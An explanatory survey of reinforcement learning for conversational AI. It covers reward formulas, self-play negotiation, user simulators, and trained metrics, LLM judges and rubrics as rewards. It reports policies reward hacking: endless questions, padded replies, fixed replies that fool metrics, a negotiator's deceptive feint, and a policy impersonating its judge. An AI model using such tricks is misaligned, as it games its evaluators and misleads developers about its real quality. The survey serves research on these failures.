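Casual chat has no task to complete, so chatbot builders could not check at the end of a conversation whether it had succeeded. In the mid-2010s they mainly trained neural networks to imitate human conversation by predicting the next turn in film subtitles or online forums. The replies were often dull, and the networks overused "I don't know" because it fits almost any message and is common in the training data. When two copies talked to each other, they could get stuck exchanging "See you later".

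Reinforcement learning required a reward and many conversations. Researchers wrote formulas for the reward and mostly had the policy practise with a copy of itself or a simulated user, because conversations with people are slow and expensive.

### Three formulas for a good turn

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) used self-play, in which two copies of a model talk to each other. The state was the last two turns, and the action was a whole utterance $a$. The reward for each utterance had three parts.

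The first part, ease of answering, penalizes utterances that invite a dull reply:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{N_s} \log p(s \mid a).$$

Here $S$ is a list of eight dull replies the team wrote down, $N_S$ is the length of the list, and $N_s$ is the number of words in reply $s$. The probability $p$ comes from the ordinary imitation model. $r_1$ is 0.69 if that model gives each word of the dull replies a probability of 0.5, and 2.3 if it gives each word 0.1.

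The second part, information flow, penalizes speakers who repeat themselves. The network represents each turn as a list of numbers $h$, and the formula compares a speaker's new turn $p_{i+1}$ with the same speaker's previous turn $p_i$:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{p_i}, h_{p_{i+1}}).$$

An exact repeat has a cosine of 1 and earns 0, while a turn with a cosine of 0.5 earns 0.69.

Semantic coherence, the third part, checks that the utterance fits the conversation:

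$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a} \log p(a \mid q_i, p_i) + \frac{1}{N_{q_i}} \log p_{\text{backward}}(q_i \mid a).$$

The first term is high if the utterance is a likely continuation of the last two turns, $p_i$ and $q_i$. The second is high if a backward model can predict the previous turn $q_i$ from the utterance. "I don't know" scores low on the second term because it could follow nearly anything.

Coherence had a weight of 0.5 and the other two rewards had 0.25 each, because a policy could otherwise earn a high reward with ungrammatical or irrelevant turns. A random remark, for example, rarely resembles the speaker's previous one, so it would score well for avoiding repetition.

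Simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average after this training, compared with 3.40 for the starting model and 2.68 for plain imitation. Length is weaker evidence of improvement than the human judgements, because Li and colleagues counted a conversation as over when a speaker gave one of eight dull replies or largely repeated an earlier turn, which is close to what the reward already penalized. Judges who read 200 simulated conversations preferred the trained model's in 72% of comparisons and the starting model's in 12%. For single replies, the split was 40% to 36%, which was not a significant difference. The training seems to have made conversations easier to continue without making each reply better. But the judges only read exchanges between two copies of a model, and nobody tested the policy with a person.

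Each formula also affected how the policy talked. The reward for ease of answering led it to end turns with a question, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?" The penalty for repetition compared only a speaker's consecutive turns, and some conversations fell into longer loops. In one, the speakers cycled through "Daniel", "How old are you?" and "Twelve. What's your name?", so each speaker repeated a line only every third of their own turns. The policy also sometimes changed the subject for no apparent reason, which avoids repetition but makes the conversation less coherent. Li and colleagues concede that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that rewards from real people would be better.

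### Rewarding questions, cheerfulness and laughter

Two studies from 2019 tried longer lists of rewards, partly drawn from psychological research on good listening. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (published in 2020), Saleh, Jaques and colleagues trained a model on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat, then let it talk to a fixed copy of itself. They stopped each conversation after three turns per speaker because longer ones tended to go off topic. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots, then computed rewards from how the people had responded, without using an artificial partner.

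| Reward | Saleh and colleagues: weight and measure | Jaques and colleagues: weight and measure |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.25: the reply has a question word and a question mark | 0.16: half a point for each |
| Sentiment | 0.15: positive tone in the system's reply | 0.14: positive tone in the person's reply |
| Change of sentiment | none | 0.14: the person's happiest moment comes after the unhappiest |
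| Similarity | 0.05: the reply is close in meaning to the user's message | 0.14: the same |
| Repetition | 0.50: a charge for reusing words from earlier turns | none |
| Toxicity | 0.05: a charge for text that a classifier rates as toxic | none |
| Laughter | none | 0.15: the number of times the person writes "ha" |
| Words elicited | none | 0.15: the length of the person's reply |
| Conversation length | none | 0.12: the number of turns, credited mostly to the later ones |

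Both studies measured sentiment with DeepMoji, a network that predicts which emojis suit a text, but one scored the policy's own replies and the other scored its conversation partner's. A policy can raise the first score by writing more cheerful replies, but to raise the second it has to get a cheerful reply from its partner.

The question reward was the easiest to exploit. Saleh and colleagues trained one chatbot for each of their five rewards with a standard policy gradient method, which treats every word as an action. The chatbot rewarded for questions quickly learned to ask the same question over and over. People who chatted with it rated its quality 2.39 and its diversity 2.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

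The team then trained five more chatbots with their own method. Before writing any words, the network picks a list of 600 numbers that represents the whole utterance, and the method uses rewards to adjust this choice as well as the words. With the same question reward, this method produced a chatbot with a quality rating of 3.27 and a diversity rating of 4.47. Its quality rating was the best of the ten chatbots, while the word-level version's was the worst, so the effect of a reward formula depends heavily on what the training can change. The word-level version also had the longest conversations of the ten, with an average length of 12.98, so a designer who took length as a sign of interest would have chosen the chatbot with the worst quality rating.

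The other rewards had milder side effects. Training against toxicity cut the share of replies with swear words from 1.5% to less than 0.5%, but it also made the chatbot respond blandly to abuse. When a tester called it an idiot, it replied that it spent a lot of time in its sunroom. The sentiment reward produced many enthusiastic replies, such as "i'm so excited for you!"

Saleh and colleagues hoped that combining all five rewards would make them harder to exploit, since the penalty for repetition counteracts the endless question. Before reinforcement learning, the model's total rating on four scales was 14.27 out of 28. It was slightly lower with the word-level method, at 13.84, and slightly higher with the utterance-level method, at 14.49. The combination apparently prevented the collapse, but the 0.22-point improvement, reported without a margin of error, is too small to show that people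 enjoyed the conversations more.

### What KL control prevented

The danger of exploitation was greater for Jaques and colleagues, because their policy learned entirely from old conversations. They used Q-learning to estimate the future reward of each of 20,000 possible next words, and the policy favoured the word with the highest estimate. For words that people had rarely or never seen in a given context, the estimates were mostly guesswork, and picking the highest one favours guesses that are too high. The policy could not discover these mistakes because it had no chance to try out new replies during training.

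They addressed this with KL control, a KL penalty with the original chatbot as the reference model. They set the penalty high enough that if the new policy always used a word the original chatbot would have chosen once in a thousand times, using that word had to add nearly 14 points of reward to offset the penalty.

Without this control, the policy asked a question and used the maximum of 30 words in every turn. One question was "where did you say to me?", which is meaningless but earns the full question reward. With KL control and the same reward, the policy produced plausible sentences that were noticeably more polite and cheerful than before, probably because friendly replies had drawn friendly responses in the recordings. People rated the fluency of one controlled version at 3.73 out of 7 and the uncontrolled policy's at 2.36. Across all ratings, the controlled versions did significantly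 better than the uncontrolled ones.

The KL-controlled versions drew more positive reactions from people than the original chatbot did, which the rewards were designed to encourage, but their quality ratings were no higher. Jaques and colleagues think this is because their rewards don't capture everything that makes a conversation good. KL control kept the policy's output recognisable as English, but the policy could still optimise an incomplete reward.

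Results from chatbots trained on one reward at a time support that explanation. The chatbot rewarded for laughter became the most supportive and cheerful, but people seldom laughed. The one rewarded for long responses became very polite but was not the best at getting them. Rewarding positive sentiment gave the highest quality rating, 2.47, and rewarding similarity gave the lowest, 1.93, but the margins of error overlapped.

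### Negotiating with a copy

Researchers don't have to invent a reward formula for a negotiation, because they can use the value of the deal. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had pairs of people divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each item was worth a different number of points to each player, neither could see the other's values, and the whole collection was worth 10 points to each. If the players failed to agree, both got nothing. The researchers trained a network to imitate 5,808 of these conversations, then improved it through self-play, using the points it earned as the reward.

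That reward depends only on how the items end up divided, so the policy isn't rewarded for keeping to English. If both copies learn together, they can drift towards any sequence of words that produces good deals between them. Lewis and colleagues found that updating both copies made their language diverge from human language, though they print no examples. To guard against this, they froze one copy, so the learner had to remain intelligible to a partner trained on human messages. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they also made one update that trained the learner to imitate people again.

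They measured the remaining drift by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts human messages better. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Some of that increase could reflect tougher bargaining, since a policy that bargains differently from people will predict their messages less well.

Training against the frozen partner kept the language under control but taught the policy the wrong lessons about how people bargain. The table gives average scores, counting failed negotiations as zero. "Planning" is a separate technique in which the system drafts ten possible messages before each turn, simulates five endings for each, and sends the one with the best average result.

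| Version | Against the frozen copy: own score, partner's score | Against people: own score, person's score | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4, 5.5 | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1, 4.2 | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3, 5.1 | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3, 4.2 | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning alone raised the score by 1.7 points against the frozen copy but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The policy had learned to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which often worked on the copy, but people preferred to walk away with nothing. It also often opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the simulated partner tended to accept whatever followed these words because, in the human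 conversations, they usually came near the end and met with little further argument.

The paper is best known for finding that, in some negotiations, the system showed interest in items that were worthless to it and later gave them up as if making a concession. In the paper's example, two hats were worth 5 points each to the system, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. It asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and offered the rest. The person accepted and got 6 points, while the system got all 10.

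Lewis and colleagues call this deception and point out that nobody designed it. The example is weaker than that description might suggest, because an honest request for the hats at the start would have given both sides the same result. If the designers wanted only points, the tactic wasn't reward hacking. But the reward didn't depend on honesty, so training would favour a misleading offer whenever it earned more points than a truthful one.

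### Choosing what to say before choosing the words

Mixing in imitation, as Lewis and colleagues did, forces a compromise, since one kind of update pursues points and the other pulls the policy back towards human wording. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, separated the two. Their network first chooses a latent action $z$, a compact code for what the reply should do, and a second part of the network turns the code into words:

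$$p(x \mid c) = p(x \mid z)\, p(z \mid c),$$

where $c$ is the conversation so far and $x$ is the reply. In their most successful version, the code consists of ten symbols with twenty possible values each, which allows about ten trillion combinations. The network learns what the codes mean by imitating human conversations. Reinforcement learning then changes only how it chooses a code, and the part that writes the words stays as it was. A conversation also contains far fewer actions this way, one per turn instead of one per word, which makes it easier to work out which action earned the reward.

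On the negotiation task, a policy that treated words as actions reached an average score of 7.61 against a simulated partner, and one with latent actions reached 7.27. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of different messages the word-level policy used across all the test negotiations from 109 to five. The policy learned to demand "hat" and "ball" several times because the simulated partner eventually gave in. The latent-action policy went from 58 different messages to 202 and used several tactics, such as asking what the partner wanted. Its perplexity was 6.14, compared with 8.23 for the word-level policy.

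The second test used the MultiWOZ booking dialogues, where a policy can raise its Success score by padding its replies. The word-level policy clearly padded its replies, whereas the later results of Du and colleagues didn't establish that their model did.

| Policy | Success | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 18.9 | 3.98 |
| Word-level, after | 79.1% | 1.4 | 17.11 |
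| Latent actions, before | 57.4% | 19.1 | 4.05 |
| Latent actions, after | 79.2% | 12.8 | 5.22 |

Asked about trains, the word-level policy produced a string of train numbers, days and places with hardly any grammar. It scored as well on Success as the latent-action policy, whose reply gave departure and arrival times and offered to book a ticket. When the researchers mixed imitation back into the word-level training, the language recovered but the success rate fell.

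Latent actions therefore protect the wording better than any of the earlier precautions, though BLEU, which measures similarity to human replies, still dropped by a third. They offer less protection against a bad reward or an unrealistic partner, because the policy can still choose fluent messages that work only on a simulator. Zhao and colleagues did not test their negotiator on people.

### How simulated users work

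The frozen negotiator is one kind of user simulator. An older kind, common in research on booking systems, follows hand-written rules. It starts with a goal, such as finding a cheap Italian restaurant and getting its phone number, and an agenda, which is a stack of things it still has to say. If the system asks about price, a rule puts "cheap" on top of the stack, and that becomes the next reply. If the system suggests somewhere expensive, a correction goes on top. The conversation ends when the stack is empty. Random choices add some variety, but a rule-based user does only what its programmers thought of. If they wrote no rule for losing patience, a policy can ask for the same detail ten times with no penalty beyond the usual one for each turn.

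Most recent work uses a large language model instead. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common version, in which researchers prompt the model to act as a human user with a given goal and to avoid being too detailed. This needs no data from people, but the simulated users are unusually cooperative and write tidy, predictable messages. A policy trained with them therefore practises on a narrow range of situations.

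Simulated users differ from real ones enough to distort results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer service tasks in which an assistant can look things up and change bookings. Assistants succeeded more often with the simulators than with people. The simulators also gave uniformly positive feedback, while people complained when they had reason to. A more capable model is not necessarily a more realistic user. In tests on the same kind of task, *OdysSim* (2026) found Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 among the least realistic simulators, and attributed this to the helpful, agreeable manner that developers train into assistants. A much smaller model trained on human behaviour scored 93.2 on how it reacted, close to the 93.5 that people scored.

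A policy can exploit such a simulator even when the reward itself is hard to game. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents to carry out requests in a database, for example in retail or travel, and counted a task as done only if the final database exactly matched the correct one. A language model played the customer, and one comparison varied its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. At 0.1, the customer phrased things in much the same way every time, and the agent's training reward rose faster and higher than at 1.0. But on $\tau^2$-bench, a separate customer service test, performance deteriorated for the agent trained with the predictable customer but not for the one trained with the more varied customer.

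*LOGIGEN* calls this risk "user-simulator hacking". An agent may learn phrases that make the simulated customer give away extra hints or respond more favourably. The database check would not catch this because the agent would still complete the task, but it would have learned how to get information out of one particular language model. The training used no KL penalty to keep the agent's wording near its starting point, though varying the simulated customer was apparently enough to prevent the decline.

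### Do the gains carry over to people?

Suh and colleagues tested this directly by training copies of the same small assistant with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model with a role-playing prompt. Another was the same language model trained further on real users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Each conversation lasted up to five exchanges and received a score from 0 to 10, the average of two LLM judges' ratings.

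They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a short piece of fiction or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better one each time.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
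| Trained with fine-tuned user vs trained with role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

"Untrained" here means the assistant before this round of reinforcement learning. Training with the role-playing user made no detectable difference to people, although it raised the judges' score for conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Training with the fine-tuned user produced a modest but real improvement.

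Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators that were not used to train it. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator scored only 72.9, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5. With the role-playing simulator, the second assistant scored 88.7, as high as the first. The researchers recommend this kind of cross-test as a cheap substitute for a study with people.

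The cross-test ranked the assistants correctly, but it would have overstated the weaker one's improvement. With the unfamiliar, more realistic user, that assistant scored 72.9, still 12 points above the untrained assistant's 60.9, yet people saw no improvement. One possible reason is that the same judges scored both the training and the cross-test, so the assistant may have adapted to them as well as to its simulated partner. On a benchmark of real user requests with three different judges, the weaker assistant beat the untrained one in only 55.4% of comparisons.

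More elaborate role-playing helped somewhat. When the researchers started conversations with a real user's first message and gave the simulator a personality trait, such as impatience, the win rate on that benchmark rose to 61.3%, compared with 68.4% for the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger language model to play the user brought no significant gain, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the win rate to 75.0%. People did not try the assistants trained with these variants, so a good role-playing prompt might still have produced a benefit they noticed.

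The choice of writing tasks probably also favoured the fine-tuned simulator. Its advantage on the benchmark was largest in creative writing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or programming, where a reply is mostly right or wrong regardless of the user.

Making simulated users more realistic has therefore become its own research topic. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains simulators by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when an LLM judge can't tell their messages from those of a real person. This reward is also a proxy that the simulators could learn to exploit, although they also did better than the alternatives in human evaluations.

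Simulating difficult users may not be enough, either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studied users who leave out things the agent needs to know. Agents trained with ideal users did worse when they met such users in simulation, but training with difficult users didn't reliably solve the problem. In one set of experiments, training with difficult users didn't raise the agents' success rate with them. The rate fell less when the user became difficult, but only because it was lower with easy users to begin with.

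*MIMESIS* (2026) evaluated its policies on nine simulated users based on language models, which guards against the quirks of any one of them. The paper acknowledges that models from different developers may share the same biases, and that nobody has yet tested the policies on people. It adds that a higher reward does not guarantee that users benefit, particularly in persuasion, where the policy's objective may conflict with the user's interests. Even a perfectly realistic simulated user would not remove that conflict, because the policy would still be rewarded for persuading and would get better practice at it.

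## Trained metrics and language models as judges

A hand-written formula rewards only the features its designers listed, such as question marks or cheerful words. A person reading the conversation can judge a reply as a whole, but training produces too many replies for people to score, so researchers have used models that imitate human readers.

Researchers build these judges in three main ways. They can train a network on many replies to predict the ratings people gave them. Without ratings, they can train it to tell the reply that came next in a real conversation from a random or machine-written one, then use its confidence that a reply is the real one as the score. Or they can use an LLM judge, which needs only a written description of a good reply.

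Researchers usually test a judge by correlating its scores with people's scores for the same replies, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. A high correlation doesn't guarantee that a policy trained to raise the judge's score will also please people, because the correlation is an average over the replies in the test, and training changes the replies. Suppose a judge overrates an odd sentence that appears in one of every thousand chatbot replies. The error hardly affects the correlation, but a policy trained on the score will use the sentence more and more often, until it appears in every reply and the judge overrates them all.

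### MILABOT in the Alexa Prize

MILABOT was a voice chatbot that a University of Montreal team entered in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams. Owners of Amazon's Echo speakers talked to the chatbots and could rate each conversation from 1 to 5. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes 22 components that proposed MILABOT's replies, including templates, a question-answering service and neural networks that drew on Reddit and film subtitles. MILABOT gave set answers to some questions, such as what its name was. Otherwise its dialogue policy chose one of the proposed replies.

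The team collected 199,678 ratings from crowd workers, who read the end of a conversation and rated four possible replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. A network learned to predict the probability of each rating, and a reply's score was the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by these probabilities. The scores correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.40.

The ratings were also a flawed guide to good conversation because workers tended to overrate generic replies, which can be acceptable once but become tiresome when a chatbot keeps using them. The team corrected for this by hand, lowering the top rating for four components that often produced such replies and taking a point off any reply made up entirely of very common words.

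They also built a reward model to predict the scores Alexa users gave at the end of a conversation. It used 23 features, such as the conversation's length, signs that the user was confused and the predicted crowd rating. The model had only 4,340 scored conversations to learn from. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.19 with users' scores and were barely more accurate than always predicting the average. Serban and colleagues point out that a single misunderstanding, a speech recognition error or the user's mood can determine the score for a whole conversation.

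The team then compared six policies in an A/B test, with about 200 users for each.

| How the policy chose replies | Average user score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that preferred two of the components | 2.86 ± 0.22 |
| Highest predicted crowd rating | 2.80 ± 0.21 |
| The same network, retrained on predicted user scores | 2.74 ± 0.21 |
| Policy gradient on users' actual scores | 2.86 ± 0.21 |
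| Policy gradient on predicted user scores | 2.84 ± 0.23 |
| Q-learning on predicted crowd ratings in simulated conversations | 3.15 ± 0.20 |

Choosing the reply with the highest predicted rating at every turn did no better than the fixed rule. The winning policy used the same ratings but learned in simulated conversations, where a reply could affect later rewards. After each reply, a network predicted the type and mood of the user's next remark, and the simulation continued from a recorded conversation that matched the prediction. The policy learned to use fewer stock phrases and more facts and news comments.

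In the simulation, this policy and the one that picked the highest predicted rating earned the same average reward per turn, −0.15, so the reward gave no sign that users would prefer one of them. The live advantage didn't last. In a second test the earlier winner scored 2.92, against 3.06 for the policy trained on users' actual scores, and in a third it scored 3.06 against 3.03. Neither difference was significant, and the later tests left out the fixed rule, so they can't show whether the earlier winner was still ahead of it. All three tests excluded users who gave no score, who were probably less satisfied.

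### Training a chatbot against published metrics

MILABOT's policy could only choose among ready-made replies, which limited how far it could exploit its reward. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) removed that limit in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* by training Blenderbot, a neural chatbot that writes its own replies. They used reinforcement learning, with one published quality metric at a time as the reward.

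The metrics need only the conversation and the reply, not a human-written answer to compare it with. USR Ret scores how well a reply fits as the next turn, and USR Full combines that score with a measure of how predictable the words are. MAUDE is a trained metric for evaluating live conversations. ATT comes from a model trained to tell human replies from machine-written ones. Deriu and colleagues compared the metrics with crowd workers' ratings on three sets of conversations. USR Ret did well, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.61, while MAUDE's ranged from 0.09 to 0.36 and ATT's from −0.10 to 0.39.

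The chatbot was trained ten times for each metric and dataset, and only the run with the highest score was kept, so this was a deliberate search for weaknesses in the metrics. The chatbot almost always ended up copying the conversation, giving one fixed reply to everything, or filling a template with words from the conversation.

| Metric and dataset | What the policy did | Example | Its average score | People's average score |
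|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE, DailyDialog | One fixed reply | It hopes things work out, then asks, "What kind of car did you get?" | 0.985 | 0.898 |
| USR Ret, DailyDialog | Copying | It repeats a patient's account of sudden pain, followed by the doctor's question | 0.998 | 0.928 |
| ATT, PersonaChat | One fixed reply | A string of "yea!!!", digits, asterisks and swear words | 0.813 | 0.0024 |
| USR Full, Empathetic Dialogues | A template | To someone pleased with a presentation: "i'm sorry to hear that. what do you mean by that?" | 7.24 | 7.61 |

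For example, MAUDE gave the car question 0.99 out of 1, even though the policy produced it in reply to someone who had just mentioned a business meeting. USR Full was harder to game than the other metrics, since its template scored slightly below human replies.

On DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, the human scores need caution because they are identical to one chatbot's on five of the six metrics. This could be a copying error, or the chatbot, which picks from stored replies, may have picked the human ones. PersonaChat has no such overlap, and the policy's strategy still scored higher than people on five of the six metrics, though on USR Full only by 7.54 to 7.51.

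USR Ret agreed closely with people's ratings but still scored copies of the conversation highly. A real reply usually shares a topic and some words with what came before, so a metric that learns to recognise real replies may also favour copied text. Ordinary chatbots seldom repeat the whole conversation, so testing the metric on their replies would be unlikely to reveal this weakness. ATT gave copied text scores near zero, but exclamation marks could easily inflate its scores.

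### A small language model as the judge

Large language models made judges easier to build, because a prompt can replace the training. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) used a language model judge to train another model to predict what a person would say next in DailyDialog conversations. The judge compared the model's reply with the person's real reply, giving up to 1 point for similar meaning and up to 1 for including all the information in the real reply. Both the trained model and the judge started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model.

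The team tested possible criteria by comparing judges' scores with human ratings of 50 replies. Scores from Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, had correlations of only about 0.35 with the human ratings on intention and style, so they dropped those criteria. The correlations were above 0.5 on similarity and completeness. They chose the small judge for training because it agreed fairly well with Claude on these two criteria and cost much less.

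During training the reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, and to about 1.8 for a version that wrote out its reasoning before replying. Two people compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The original model had a win rate of 36.5%. Neither model trained with the judge won any comparisons, and the version with the higher reward assigned the real replies a far lower probability.

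Reasoning itself wasn't the cause. When the team instead rewarded reasoning that made the person's actual reply more probable, the win rate rose to 49.75%, close to a tie with real people. Plain imitation reached 47.25%.

Gandhi and colleagues list the tricks that the judge rewarded:

- very long replies;
- needless restatements of details from the conversation;
- superfluous clarifying questions;
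- several possible replies at once, with the alternatives in parentheses;
- word-for-word repetition of recent turns.

The criteria help explain some of these tricks. Neither penalizes extra text, and a monologue or a set of alternatives is more likely to include what the person really said. The booking rewards that gave full marks for unrequested information had the same weakness. Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, and the team also tried a reward based on length, but that led to new tricks.

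All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which is encouraging, but the policy had learned them by training against the small judge. The team never trained a policy against Claude because of the cost, so the comparison can't show which tricks a policy would learn if it were trained against the stronger judge.

### Scalar and generative judges in Echo-N1

Echo-N1 is a companion chatbot that the company NatureSelect trained to sound human and respond with empathy. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares judges for both qualities, first on labelled examples and then as rewards in training.

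For empathy, they compared a scalar reward model, which directly outputs a number, with a generative one, which writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. The scalar model was WorldPM, which has 72 billion parameters. The generative judge had 32 billion. It uses the conversation $h$ to infer what the user is like and needs, then decides whether the policy's reply $y$ suits that user better than a reference reply $y_{\text{ref}}$ written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise:

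$$r_{\text{empathy}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\,p(y \text{ is empathetic} \mid h) > p(y_{\text{ref}} \text{ is empathetic} \mid h)\,\big].$$

For humanlikeness, the team trained two generative judges to decide whether a person or a machine had written a reply. One took only the reply as input, and the other also took the conversation.

| Judge | Correct on the test set | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
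| Empathy, scalar | 98.0% | Replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps |
| Empathy, generative | 93.3% | The reward rose steadily, with no sudden jumps |
| Humanlikeness, reply only | 90.8% | Replies sounded natural but ignored logic |
| Humanlikeness, with the conversation | 89.5% | Replies were both natural and coherent enough to use |

In both comparisons, the policy exploited the judge that had done better on the test. A harder test, using strange replies the team had collected from an earlier policy that fooled an LLM judge, would have made the choice worse. The humanlikeness judge that saw only the reply classified 90.6% of these correctly, while the one that proved usable in training classified 31.3%. A judge's accuracy on old exploits is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will resist new ones.

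The scalar model's weakness came from its data. Annotators' preferred replies were usually longer, and the model apparently learned to reward length whatever the reply said. This shortcut gave the right answer most of the time on the test set.

The generative judge's advantage in training may not come entirely from its written reasoning. When the scalar model's raw score was the reward, hacking began after about 3,000 training samples. It began after about 4,000 when the reward was the estimated chance of beating a reference reply, and later still when that chance was converted to a yes or no. The generative judge's reward was also a yes-or-no comparison with a reference reply, and its training run included the humanlikeness reward as well. The 98.0% and 93.3% aren't strictly comparable, because the generative judge had to give the right answer with the two replies in both orders.

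Zhang and colleagues also found that a generally capable model can be a poor judge of some qualities. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all leading models in 2025, to tell human replies from machine-written ones. The models' accuracy was between 42% and 51%, about the same as guessing on a balanced test. Gemini did much better at judging empathy, but only with a prompt so long that using it in training would have been too slow and expensive.

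With the chosen judges, reinforcement learning produced a model that beat the original Qwen3-32B in 79.9% of comparisons. The trained model met the standard for success in 14 of 30 simulated emotional conversations, while the original met it in none. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged both evaluations and had also written the reference replies used in training, so it may have favoured a style the policy had learned from it. On the company's test of memory, consistency and common sense, the score fell from 45.5 to 34.6. Ordinary fine-tuning before reinforcement learning caused this decline, and reinforcement learning recovered part of it.

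### Scoring against a rubric

Many developers now break the judge's verdict down into a rubric, a checklist written for the particular request. An LLM judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a headache. The rubric gives 5 points for naming a warning sign that needs a doctor, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and 2 for making no false claims. A reply that names a warning sign and says nothing false earns 0.7. Adding the question raises the reward to 1, even if the user has already said how long the pain has lasted.

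Most experiments with rubrics concern medical and scientific questions, where answers are easier to check than in casual chat. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded Qwen's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

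A stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, so strictness alone can't explain why one curve fell while the other rose. Claude's errors might have changed as the answers changed, but the answers also became more uniform and template-like, which fits the explanation that the policy was exploiting the training judge.

Earlier research had found that LLM judges can favour long answers, self-praise and sycophancy. To study reward hacking, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in the judge in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a certain format. They recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could see when the policy began optimising for the bonus.

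It did so in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset. On instruction-following tasks, it began to exploit the bonus for particular words after 116 steps, the one for format after 301 and the one for self-praise after 478. It exploited features sooner if they were more common in good answers at the start. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, so ordinary training encouraged them before the policy had learned to exploit them. Self-praise was clearly less common in successful answers, so ordinary training discouraged it.

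The hack made the model worse at following instructions. On an instruction-following test, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without the planted bonus for self-praise, and 23.7 after training with it. Yet on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses an LLM judge, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5 and the one trained without it scored 8.5. Checking the policy with another LLM judge could therefore have hidden the decline.

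Some policies address the judge directly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy trained on mathematics with an ordinary LLM judge earned more reward but became less accurate. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge, used authoritative language and declared problems flawed.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the reward from such tricks by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. Dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score for science answers late in training from 50.4 to 57.4. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when none were dropped. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes fixing defects in the rubrics before training.

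### How much a stronger judge helps

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a kind of comparison that was too expensive for Gandhi and colleagues. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and used a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as the reference. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of the criteria in each field.

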